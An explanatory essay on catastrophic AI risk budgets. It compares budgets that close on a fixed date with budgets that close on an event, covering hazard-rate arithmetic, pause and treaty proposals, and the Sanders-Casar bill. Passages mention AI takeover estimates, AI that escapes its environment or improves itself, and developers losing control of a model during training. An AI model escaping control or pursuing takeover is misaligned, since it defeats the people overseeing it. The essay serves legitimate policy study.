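# Ending a Catastrophic AI Risk Budget on a Fixed Date or on a Milestone

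## What a catastrophic AI risk budget is and why it needs an end

A catastrophic AI risk budget is an upper limit on the total probability that AI development causes a catastrophe during a stated period. The limit can apply to one developer, a country or the whole world. A government that sets a budget of 10 percent for the next ten years accepts a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe in that time and commits to keeping the chance from going higher. The idea comes partly from aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long set numerical limits on the accidents they will tolerate, and partly from the mathematics that economists use to study the survival of civilization.

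The budget horizon is the period over which an assessor (the person or body that estimates the risk) adds up the risk, and it has to end somehow. A date-ended budget closes on a calendar day chosen in advance, such as the last day of 2036. An event-ended budget closes when someone with the authority to do so declares that a stated event, the closing event, has happened. That event might be researchers verifying a safety result, governments signing an agreement, or AI reaching some level of capability. Few authors compare the two arrangements by name. The positions for and against each come from proposals for risk caps, pauses and treaties, and from economic models that mostly address other questions.

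### From a tolerance to a budget

Definitions of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies. It reports that xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a theoretical economics paper, reserves the word "catastrophe" for human extinction and equally complete and permanent losses of welfare. A catastrophic risk budget concerns the severe end of that range, meaning extinction or AI systems permanently taking control from humanity. The definition matters as much as the percentage, because a 10 percent chance of a billion-dollar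 loss over a decade would be a minor risk to a government's finances.

Risk managers start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that an organization commits not to exceed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers express it as a probability and a severity per unit of time. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The paper describes the tolerance as a "budget" that developers "spend" as they build models. Better coding ability also helps attackers, so a developer that wants it might assign more of the budget to cyber-misuse and less to other risks.

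*CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating AI risk continually, also uses the word "budget". It divides a total allowable risk among datasets, hardware and models, and is meant to calculate at every instant how much of the total each component is using. One component can exceed its share while another uses less than its own, so staying within the total does not prove that every component has stayed within its share.

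A yearly tolerance and a ceiling that applies at every moment both limit the level of risk. A developer can meet a tolerance of 1 percent a year every year for a century. A budget limits total risk, so any risk the developer takes this year leaves less for later years. A yearly tolerance can be turned into a budget by adding up the yearly amounts, but only over a period with a first day and a last day.

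### What developers do now

Companies' current practice is far from this. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed expressed its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. Meta scored highest on the criteria for setting a tolerance, at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 percent and xAI at 13 percent. The rest scored below 10 percent. OpenAI's policy quantifies the harm, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell from it what probability of that harm the company would accept.

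Developers mostly set capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of performance on a test, such as a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (April 2026) found that thresholds were still the usual way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also found that developers tend to judge risks one at a time, and that the rules for combining them into an overall judgment are often missing or unstated. A developer that never adds its risks together cannot tell whether the total is within a budget.

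Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argued that limiting risk itself is more principled than limiting capability, but that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and that a hard limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommended using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. Researchers have since built quantitative models of nine kinds of cyberattack. But a catastrophic risk budget also has to count loss of control over AI, for which, as Ziosi and colleagues note, there are no relevant historical data.

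Still, without a total, a gradual rise in risk can go unnoticed. Many developers measure the danger of a new model against a baseline that changes over time, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Each release can look only slightly worse than what is already on the market while absolute risk climbs across the industry, a pattern that Ziosi and colleagues compare to a frog in slowly heating water. An assessor who counted total risk from a fixed starting day would notice the climb, provided the estimates were reasonably accurate.

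### Hazard rates and the 10 percent example

The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner plot this rate against time and treat the area under the curve as the cumulative risk. Another name for the area is the cumulative hazard, written H. If λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t and the horizon lasts T years, then

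H = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where P is the probability that catastrophe happens before the horizon closes and e is the constant 2.718. The exponential appears because a final catastrophe can happen only once, so that the danger in year five counts only in those futures that got through the first four years. Hazards add up directly; probabilities do not. Two successive periods that each carry a 5 percent chance of catastrophe come to 9.75 percent together, a little short of 10.

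For example, a budget of 10 percent sets P to 0.10, which gives H = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. That allows a steady hazard rate of about 1.05 percent a year over ten years, or 0.26 percent a year over forty. The table, also an illustration, shows the steady rate that would exactly use up the budget over each horizon, and the chance of catastrophe over that horizon if developers kept to the ten-year rate throughout.

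| Horizon | Steady rate that uses up a 10 percent budget | Chance of catastrophe at 1.05 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05 percent a year | 10 percent |
| 20 years | 0.53 percent a year | 19 percent |
| 40 years | 0.26 percent a year | 34 percent |
| 100 years | 0.11 percent a year | 65 percent |

A developer who hears only "no more than 10 percent" therefore cannot say whether a rate of 1.05 percent a year is within the limit or four times too high. The total means nothing until someone supplies the period. (None of these rates is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural hazard of existential catastrophe, from asteroids and the like, below one in 870,000 a year, and even the forty-year budget allows a rate at least two thousand times higher.)

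The budget's period could in principle be endless, but that would be a strange thing to ask of anyone, and no assessor could check a promise about every future year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a hazard rate stuck at any positive level makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Humanity has a chance of lasting only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, which roughly requires the world to keep getting safer without limit. To continue the illustration, if developers start at 1.05 percent a year and the rate then declines by a constant proportion, they would have to halve it about every seven years to stay within 10 percent for all time.

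Risk limits in older industries don't need an end date. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules hold the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and that British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. Limits like these can be set per unit of exposure, with no expiry, because the industry survives a crash and can investigate and redesign. Extinction would leave nobody to apply next year's limit, so a catastrophic AI risk budget needs to cap the total risk over a period with an end.

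### Danger from running AI and danger from advancing it

Hazard can arise in two ways. State hazard grows with the time that people spend in a dangerous condition. For a family sleeping in a house with faulty wiring, every night adds to the chance of a fire. Step hazard comes with a change from one condition to another. A patient who needs an operation under general anaesthetic faces much the same danger whether the hospital books it for March or for June. According to the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The entry's standard example of a state risk is an asteroid collision, which becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids.

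State hazard from AI is the danger that builds up the longer systems of a given capability operate. The longer a model that can help build a biological weapon stays in service, the more time people have to misuse it. Step hazard is the danger that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. For example, Campos and colleagues point out that developers could lose control of a model during training, before anyone has deployed it.

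Whether state risk or step risk dominates is open to dispute. EA Forum describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, attributes a similar view to Bostrom, that the state risks of remaining in a world without advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of creating it. But that comparison only covers the period before advanced AI. Once capable systems are in daily use, operating them creates state risk too, so a budget has to cover both kinds of risk.

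Economists have modelled step hazard as a game of Russian roulette, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that in such a model, developing the same technologies sooner does not change the probability of catastrophe. Forgoing some of the technologies does reduce that probability.

The two kinds of hazard add together. Suppose, again as an illustration, that developers plan three advances within ten years and that each carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The advances use about 0.061 of the 0.105 available. The remaining 0.045 or so allows a hazard rate of 0.45 percent a year for running the systems between advances, less than half of what the budget would allow if there were no advances. Extra years use up only the part of the budget set aside for operation, unless they bring extra advances, so the mix of hazards affects the choice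 between a date and an event.

### What stops when the horizon closes

The dangerous period is the time during which AI development carries a substantial risk of catastrophe, regardless of the budget's horizon. The horizon can end while the danger is at its height, or continue for years after the danger has passed. People who talk about ending a limit on AI may mean ending the counting of risk, a cap on risk or a pause in development, so it also matters which of these stops on the last day.

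The budget ends when the assessor stops counting risk against it. Any danger after that day falls outside the budget, though lawmakers may open a new one the next day. A risk cap is a separate instrument that limits the hazard rate itself, for example to 1 percent per company per month. One company running constantly at that cap would use up a 10 percent budget in about ten and a half months, so a regulator who wanted both would need to set them together. The regulator could also let the budget end after ten years and leave the cap in force.

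Pausing the development of more capable AI systems does not bring the risk to zero. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting a July 2026 interview about the scenario for the podcast 80,000 Hours, explain that the plan pauses in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, still puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 percent. Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under a plan with strong international cooperation and ten years of heavy investment in safety, compared with 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort. At face value, Greenblatt's plan would fit within a 10 percent budget and Kokotajlo's would not, but the comparison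 is fair only if the two estimates cover the same outcomes over the same years.

A pause is in effect a very small risk budget for new advances. Developers may take few or no further steps, while the AI already in use keeps running and its state hazard keeps adding up. Governments that impose a pause must still decide when to lift it. They can set a date, or they can wait until researchers have good grounds for believing that progress is safe, even if that takes decades, as some proposals for a global halt would require.

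## The case for ending the budget on a fixed date

Everyone can tell when a date has passed. If a government closes its risk budget on the last day of 2036, developers, ministers and rival governments can all read the end of it off a calendar, and nobody has to rule on anything. An event-ended budget needs somebody to declare that, say, a safety method works, and companies with billions of dollars riding on the answer would have every reason to lean on that person. A date leaves them nothing to lean on. (This only covers the ending. Companies can still press the assessor for a low estimate of the risk they have run, whichever way the budget ends.)

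A date also limits the losses from restraint. A company that knows it can't train a more capable model for ten years can work out the lost revenue and build something else in the meantime. It can't do that calculation if the rule is to wait until AI is safe. Delay may also harm people outside these companies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day and argues that advanced AI might prevent a great many of them. At that rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years. Someone who takes that number seriously might still accept a limit that was certain to end after ten years, but refuse an open-ended one.

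A fixed date also puts pressure on the people involved. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. In a 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called a stated number of years "a forcing function" because it makes the people drafting a policy check whether their measures would hold for that long. Legislators would have to extend the budget or let it lapse, and anyone who wanted more time would have to ask for it openly. Safety researchers would know when they would be asked for results. Without a deadline, Bostrom suggests, a decision to go ahead could be put off forever, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps thinking "not today". Bostrom finds this most worrying where a single dominant actor or an international body has broad discretion over timing.

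These arguments would work for a period of almost any length. Why the period should be fairly short is a separate matter.

### Why the time might run out

In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), Scott Alexander argues that the world should finish whatever it wants to do with an AI slowdown "within a decade or two", and he gives four reasons for not taking longer. Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, was writing in support of its successor, AI 2040.

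The biggest risk is that the agreement behind the slowdown collapses. Alexander's examples are the START nuclear treaties, which held for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If the United States and China stop racing, and their deal fails before anyone has learned to control more capable AI, the race resumes roughly where it left off. As an illustration, an agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, 36 percent of lasting twenty and 8 percent of lasting fifty.

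The safe length of a delay also depends on how much computing power is hidden from inspectors, who can't count the chips they fail to find. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Alexander assumes the worst case, in which a government has hidden the other 1.5 percent and is using them to train a dangerous military AI. Such a small project would progress slowly, but it would continue while the inspected projects were paused. The group calculates that it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and thereby gain a decisive advantage over the other side.

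Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving. Inspection is feasible now because training the most capable AI takes data centers the size of small cities. Once a university department's hardware is enough, anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers, and neither side could verify that the other is keeping its word. Alexander thinks governments could slow this progress cheaply but could stop it only with measures that look authoritarian or with a general economic slowdown. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, fears this could happen sooner, possibly within a few years, and concludes that governments should ban superintelligence now. Miotti sets no end date for the ban, though cheaper hardware would make it harder to enforce every year.

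In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), the writer David Wood argues that a pause need not be short-lived. He expects narrow AI tools to improve monitoring at least as fast as developers improve training. He also expects fewer people to want superintelligence once they understand the danger and see what limited AI can do for them. Wood offers no measurements to support either prediction, but if monitoring keeps pace with hardware, Alexander's second and third reasons are much weaker.

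Alexander's last reason is that other dangers grow while AI is delayed. Over the next five years, Alexander worries much less about nuclear war and engineered pandemics than about AI. But over a longer delay, safety work lowers the risk from AI while the risk from everything else rises, up to a point where the world has waited too long. Alexander guesses that this point is decades away, not centuries. Bostrom compares a world that delays AI to a patient with heart disease who puts off surgery in the hope of a better surgeon, and may die of the disease first. In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best delay is a single-digit number of years, though Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which favors a shorter delay.

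The trade-off has a simple form. If m is the yearly hazard from everything other than AI, and p(t) is the chance that launching superintelligence after t years causes a catastrophe, then the chance of coming through both is

S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

The chance of both surviving the wait and launching safely is highest when one more year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as one more year of waiting would lower the chance of reaching it. For illustration, suppose the danger at launch starts at 20 percent and declines at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about 8 years. At 0.2 percent it is after 23 years, and at 0.1 percent after 30. So there is a time to stop waiting, but it depends on the background hazard, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

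Alexander doesn't want the date to bind. The planners at AI Futures Project asked Alexander to stress that their pace is provisional and that they would recommend going slower if circumstances in the 2030s called for it. Once fully aligned AI is guarding against war and broken treaties, Alexander would happily give it until 2100 to make sure that superintelligence is safe. The four reasons support planning to finish by roughly a certain year. Justifying a budget that closes on a certain day also requires believing that the limits should end that day even if the treaty is holding and no hidden project has caught up. The first three reasons don't support that belief, since each is a fear that the limits will fail early.

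### Six months and twenty years

The best-known proposal with a date is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

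*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) defends a six-month pause as too short for rivals to catch up. It also concedes that the oversight, auditing and coordination the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". So six months was a period that labs might tolerate, and the institute hoped it would build the political will for those measures.

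The leading labs did not pause, and training was still under way when the six months ended in September 2023. Some people who took the danger seriously had disliked the timing. Alexander's survey of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading labs would save their delay for when it could do the most good and would probably not use six months of it straight away. Bostrom adds that after a pause that comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. The institute's own 2025 statement, with about 134,000 signatures, sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, and strong public support.

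ControlAI proposed a much longer period in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), which sets out measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. According to Wood's summary, the measures include bans on AI that can break out of its environment and on AI that improves other AI at machine speed, as well as licenses for training advanced systems. Other AI development would continue. Later phases would build a stable international system and then a science of intelligence good enough to predict what a new AI can do before anyone builds it.

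In the interview, Miotti explained the choice of twenty years mostly by how slowly governments move. New institutions take a long time to set up, agreement is hard to reach, and people tend to underestimate how long complicated projects will take. Miotti thought the work might be possible in under twenty years but wanted a margin, because missing the deadline could mean extinction. Miotti agreed when the interviewer, Gus Docker, said that in principle the world should hold off for as long as the problems take to solve, and that twenty years was useful as something for people to "coalesce around".

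Miotti used the twenty years in that exchange to test how durable the policies were, and elsewhere in the interview the figure was "at least 20 years". The 2023 letter also asked for "at least" six months. Both proposals set a minimum length for restraint, whereas a budget's closing date sets a maximum. Nobody behind either proposal argued that the limits should lapse on a set date regardless of what researchers had learned by then.

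ControlAI's more recent material doesn't mention the twenty years. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its campaign that builds on *A Narrow Path*, asks for bans and licensing without a time limit, as does Miotti's 2026 article. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, counts ControlAI among the groups behind the call for a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus and public support. The sponsors of the two most prominent dated proposals thus now put forward conditions instead. That leaves few advocates of a calendar limit on its own, though it doesn't refute the case for one.

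### If the danger outlasts the date

The main objection to a fixed date is that it may fall in the middle of the dangerous period. Developers would then be running the same systems at the same hazard rate after that date, but nobody would be counting the risk against a budget.

Step hazard is particularly easy to move past the closing date. Suppose a developer plans an advance for November 2036 that carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, then postpones it until January 2037. The risk counted against the budget falls by about two percentage points, but the actual danger stays the same unless researchers make the advance safer in those eight weeks. A closing date can also tempt developers to use up the remaining budget before it lapses, much as government departments rush to spend their money at the end of the financial year.

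Governments can renew a budget that ends on a fixed date, but renewal takes a new political decision, and if nobody makes one the limits disappear. A government that wants to leave an international budget can simply withhold its agreement when the term ends. If each renewal had an 80 percent chance of passing, a budget that needed three renewals would have about an even chance of getting them all. Renewal also brings back the lobbying that a fixed date was supposed to prevent, now aimed at the people who vote on the extension. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay on AI moratoriums, argues that any broad moratorium needs a body with the power to make decisions, because technology soon outpaces a fixed policy. Where such a body exists, the closing date is more like a scheduled review.

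A fixed date works better if governments decide beforehand what will follow it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats a short pause as time to prepare a stable, long-term moratorium.

Renewal can also become a habit. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became a complete phase-out. Bostrom fears that governments could likewise extend an AI pause indefinitely without ever deciding to make it permanent. Anyone who accepted a date because it limited what they would give up would then lose that limit.

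Even when renewal goes smoothly, there is the question of how much risk the new budget allows. If legislators set a fresh 10 percent for every ten-year term, the permitted chance of catastrophe builds up just as it does at a constant hazard rate, to 19 percent after one renewal and 27 percent after two. Each government along the way could truthfully report that it had stayed within its budget. (These figures and the ones that follow are illustrations.)

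Legislators could avoid this by extending the date without adding to the total. If developers had used 8 percent by the end of 2036, they would have only about 2.2 percent for the next ten years, and would have to cut their hazard rate to roughly a quarter of its previous level. A gentler rule would halve the budget at each renewal, which would keep the total below 19 percent however many terms followed. Either rule would limit the total only if later legislators kept to it. They could instead refill the budget, and in 2036 companies facing a three-quarters cut in their hazard rate would ask them to do so.

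## The case for ending the budget when a stated event occurs

If a budget is meant to limit the risk that the world runs during the dangerous period of AI development, it should last as long as that period does. The danger depends on what AI systems can do and on how well people understand and control them, and neither changes on a fixed schedule. Similarly, when police cordon off a street around an unexploded wartime bomb, they reopen it once the disposal team has made the bomb safe, not at a time announced in advance.

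The pace of AI development can also change faster than legislators revise their dates. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Anyone who chose a closing date in 2025 by extending the earlier trend would now see about twice as much progress in each remaining month as they had expected.

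Ending the budget on an event also keeps the limits in force if nobody acts, whereas a fixed date would let them lapse. A company that wants the limits gone can wait for a date to pass, but if the closing event is a safety result, the company has a reason to pay for safety research.

The drawback is that nobody knows how long the budget has to last. Suppose governments expect the event within ten years and let developers use up a 10 percent budget at 1.05 percent a year. If the event hasn't happened by then, nothing is left, and developers must stop everything that carries appreciable risk until the event occurs. Using a tenth of the remaining budget each year would avoid this. The permitted rate would start at about 1.05 percent a year and fall to 0.37 percent after ten years, and the budget would never quite run out.

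### When researchers can show that AI is safe

The most detailed proposal for waiting on a safety result comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which could take decades. Alignment means giving AI systems goals compatible with what people want.

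The coalition would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use today's AI. The coalition would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms make a model more capable without more computing power.

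An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), states the closing event more generally. It describes a global moratorium that lasts until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "off switch", the means of halting AI, so that countries can cooperate on it before they agree that a halt is necessary. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would stop developers from training models stronger than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely", and wants democratic control over any that follow. It accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end.

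The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence adds public consent to scientific consensus. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a Senate bill, quotes it as calling for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is both that consensus and "strong public buy-in". Strictly read, "not lifted before" sets when a prohibition may end but doesn't require it to end. The statement asks for both conditions because public support, unlike scientific consensus, concerns who has the right to accept the risk, and voters could withhold it long after the danger had passed or give it while the danger was still high.

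Of the three kinds of closing event, a safety result comes closest to marking the end of the danger, because it is defined in terms of the danger, though some danger could remain afterward.

An alignment method that works on one generation of AI may fail on the next. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. The definition of the closing event therefore has to include which systems it covers. "Researchers have solved alignment" is too vague. A better definition would be "researchers have shown that this method works on models up to this level", which would close the budget only for those models.

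Alignment also leaves other dangers in place. Making a model do exactly what its user wants doesn't stop a user who wants a biological weapon. And an alignment method protects people only where developers use it, and a company in a hurry might skip an expensive one.

A more careful rule would close the budget once developers had applied the method to the systems in use and the assessor estimated that the remaining hazard rate was below a stated figure, such as one in ten thousand a year. The budget would then end based on a measurement of the danger itself. The rule would also give "without catastrophic risk" a numerical threshold, which it needs because a technology this powerful is unlikely to be free of risk. However, it may not be possible to verify that the hazard rate is below the threshold.

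Scher and colleagues at MIRI would not accept the 10 percent budget in the running example. They call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that regulators impose strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who finds their standard too strict could still use their event to decide when the budget ends.

### When a joint limit replaces a national one

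A national budget limits only the risk from developers that one government controls, so a government might reasonably adopt one as a stopgap and end it when several countries agree on a joint budget. PauseAI suggests a similar sequence for pauses. It wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, but doesn't expect any of them to hold back for long while others continue. It aims for a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations.

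Scher and colleagues estimate that a stopgap pause by the United States alone might work for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. A rule that ends the national limit when the treaty begins follows easily from the reasoning, though neither proposal sets one.

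Signing a treaty ends the need for a separate national count, but it doesn't immediately make any AI model safer, because the same systems are still running in the same data centers. It may reduce danger later if countries trust each other to hold back and therefore stop racing.

It would be safer to end a national budget when the joint budget takes effect than when the agreement is signed. Before the coalition that MIRI proposes could tell who was complying, its members would have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Ending the national budget at signing would therefore leave a gap, perhaps of years, in which neither budget was working.

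Negotiators would also have to decide what to do about risk already taken. Suppose a country's developers have used 6 percentage points of a 10 percent budget when a joint budget opens with a fresh 10 percent. The permitted total is then 15.4 percent. To hold the total at 10 percent, the joint budget would have to open with about 4.3 percent. Governments whose developers had taken few risks so far would object, with some justification, to starting with so little because of risks that others took.

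The joint limit could also be looser than the national one, because treaties are compromises. A government with a strict budget might keep its own law in force as a minimum and treat the joint budget as an additional limit. The national budget would then have no closing event, at least until the joint limit is as strict.

### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a stated event occurs. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they say the pause would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has "clear rules and model review processes" to make development and deployment safe. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*,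 reports that the regulator, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, must be fully staffed before the pause ends, and that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

Restrictions would continue after the pause. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

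These conditions do not exactly fit any of the three usual kinds of closing event. They most resemble the handover from a national limit to a joint one, because a permanent system of supervision replaces a temporary limit. All of them concern the regulator, and none requires researchers to have learned how to control more capable AI. The danger remaining when the pause ends would depend on how strict the rules were and how well the department enforced them. A competent regulator with weak rules would satisfy the conditions, and if "fully staffed" is meant literally, vacancies might prevent a regulator with excellent rules from satisfying them.

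Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, would make the end of a pause depend on knowledge as well as institutions. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the permanent ban but says a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be needed until people have "much better ideas about regulation and alignment". This condition is vague, but a regulator could not meet it just by hiring more staff.

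The bill also directs the American government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, though the end of the pause doesn't depend on one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month lead gives that objection some force, because setting up a cabinet department seems likely to take longer than that, and the pause would then outlast the lead it relies on.

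Sanders had already proposed a different closing event, a vote by Congress, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that March. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reported that construction would stop until Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium". A later Congress can repeal any statutory limit, whatever its text says, but this bill names no other way out, so the moratorium could never end by default.

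Neither the ban nor the pause has become law. In September, Cappelletti judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI.

### When AI reaches a stated capability

A budget could also start and end when AI reaches specified levels of capability. For example, it might start when AI can do all the work of writing software and end when AI outperforms top human experts at intellectual work generally. Lawmakers who expected most of the danger to come between those two points could set one total for the whole period, whether it lasted eight months or eight years.

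If the budget ends at a milestone, every advance up to that point counts against it, so a developer can't escape the count by postponing a risky step. The milestone can be defined by performance on tests, which is easier to observe than safety. And people who expect AI to do most of the safety research might want to set the next budget once they have such AI to help them, when they should know more about the danger than anyone does now.

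But the danger may be near its peak when this budget closes. AI that outperforms top experts can presumably outperform the experts who build AI. Scher and colleagues fear that systems able to automate AI research could set off rapid and uncontrollable gains in capability, and they designed their agreement to stop progress before anyone builds such systems. The forecasts they cite for when AI research will be automated have median dates from 2028 to 2033.

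The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the same ability. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six. The bill would therefore criminalize an achievement that would come well before the budget closed. It would also limit what was allowed after the pause. The sponsors say that today's models can already automate research, and if they are right, companies applying for charters would first have to remove that ability from their models.

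AI companies have mostly treated greater capability as a reason to start restricting development. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites past statements by three of them. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their technology exceeded what they could operate safely and safeguards were missing. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In each case, greater capability triggers the restriction and better safeguards lift it.

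Ending the budget at a capability level, such as when AI outperforms top experts, also rewards the wrong work, because a company can end its limits by building more powerful AI, which the limits were meant to keep in check. If the budget ends on a safety result instead, an impatient company can at least try to produce that result.

In AI Futures Project's 2040 scenario, AI development pauses for a long time at systems that outperform top human experts. If a risk budget closed when AI reached that level, the assessor would count the danger of getting there but not the danger of the following years, when those systems are at work throughout the economy. A capability level makes more sense as the boundary between two budgets. The second would open on the day the first closes, and any unused risk would carry over under a rule that governments had agreed beforehand.

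### How the type of hazard affects the choice

The choice between a date and an event also depends on whether most of the danger comes from operating AI or from advancing it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that developers working at full speed need 18 months to get from today's AI to a much more capable level. Over that period, operating the systems they have creates a state hazard of 0.693, and the advances themselves create a step hazard of 0.693. Either hazard alone would mean a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Together they add up to 1.386, which means a 75 percent chance.

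Suppose governments make the developers spread the same advances evenly over 36 months, and nobody learns anything about safety in the extra time. The developers take the same steps, so the step hazard stays at 0.693. They operate dangerous systems for twice as long, so the state hazard doubles to 1.386. The total hazard is 2.079, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent.

| | Full speed, 18 months | Slower, 36 months | Slower, counted only to month 18 |
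|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Total hazard | 1.386 | 2.079 | 1.040 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75 percent | 87.5 percent | 65 percent |

An assessor whose budget closed at month 18 would record a 65 percent risk for the slower path, because half the steps and half the operating time would remain. Slowing down would appear to have cut the risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, when it had actually raised the risk to 87.5 percent. If the world survived the first 18 months, it would face another 65 percent chance of catastrophe in the second 18, with no budget in force. A budget that closed when development reached the target level would count the full risk on either path.

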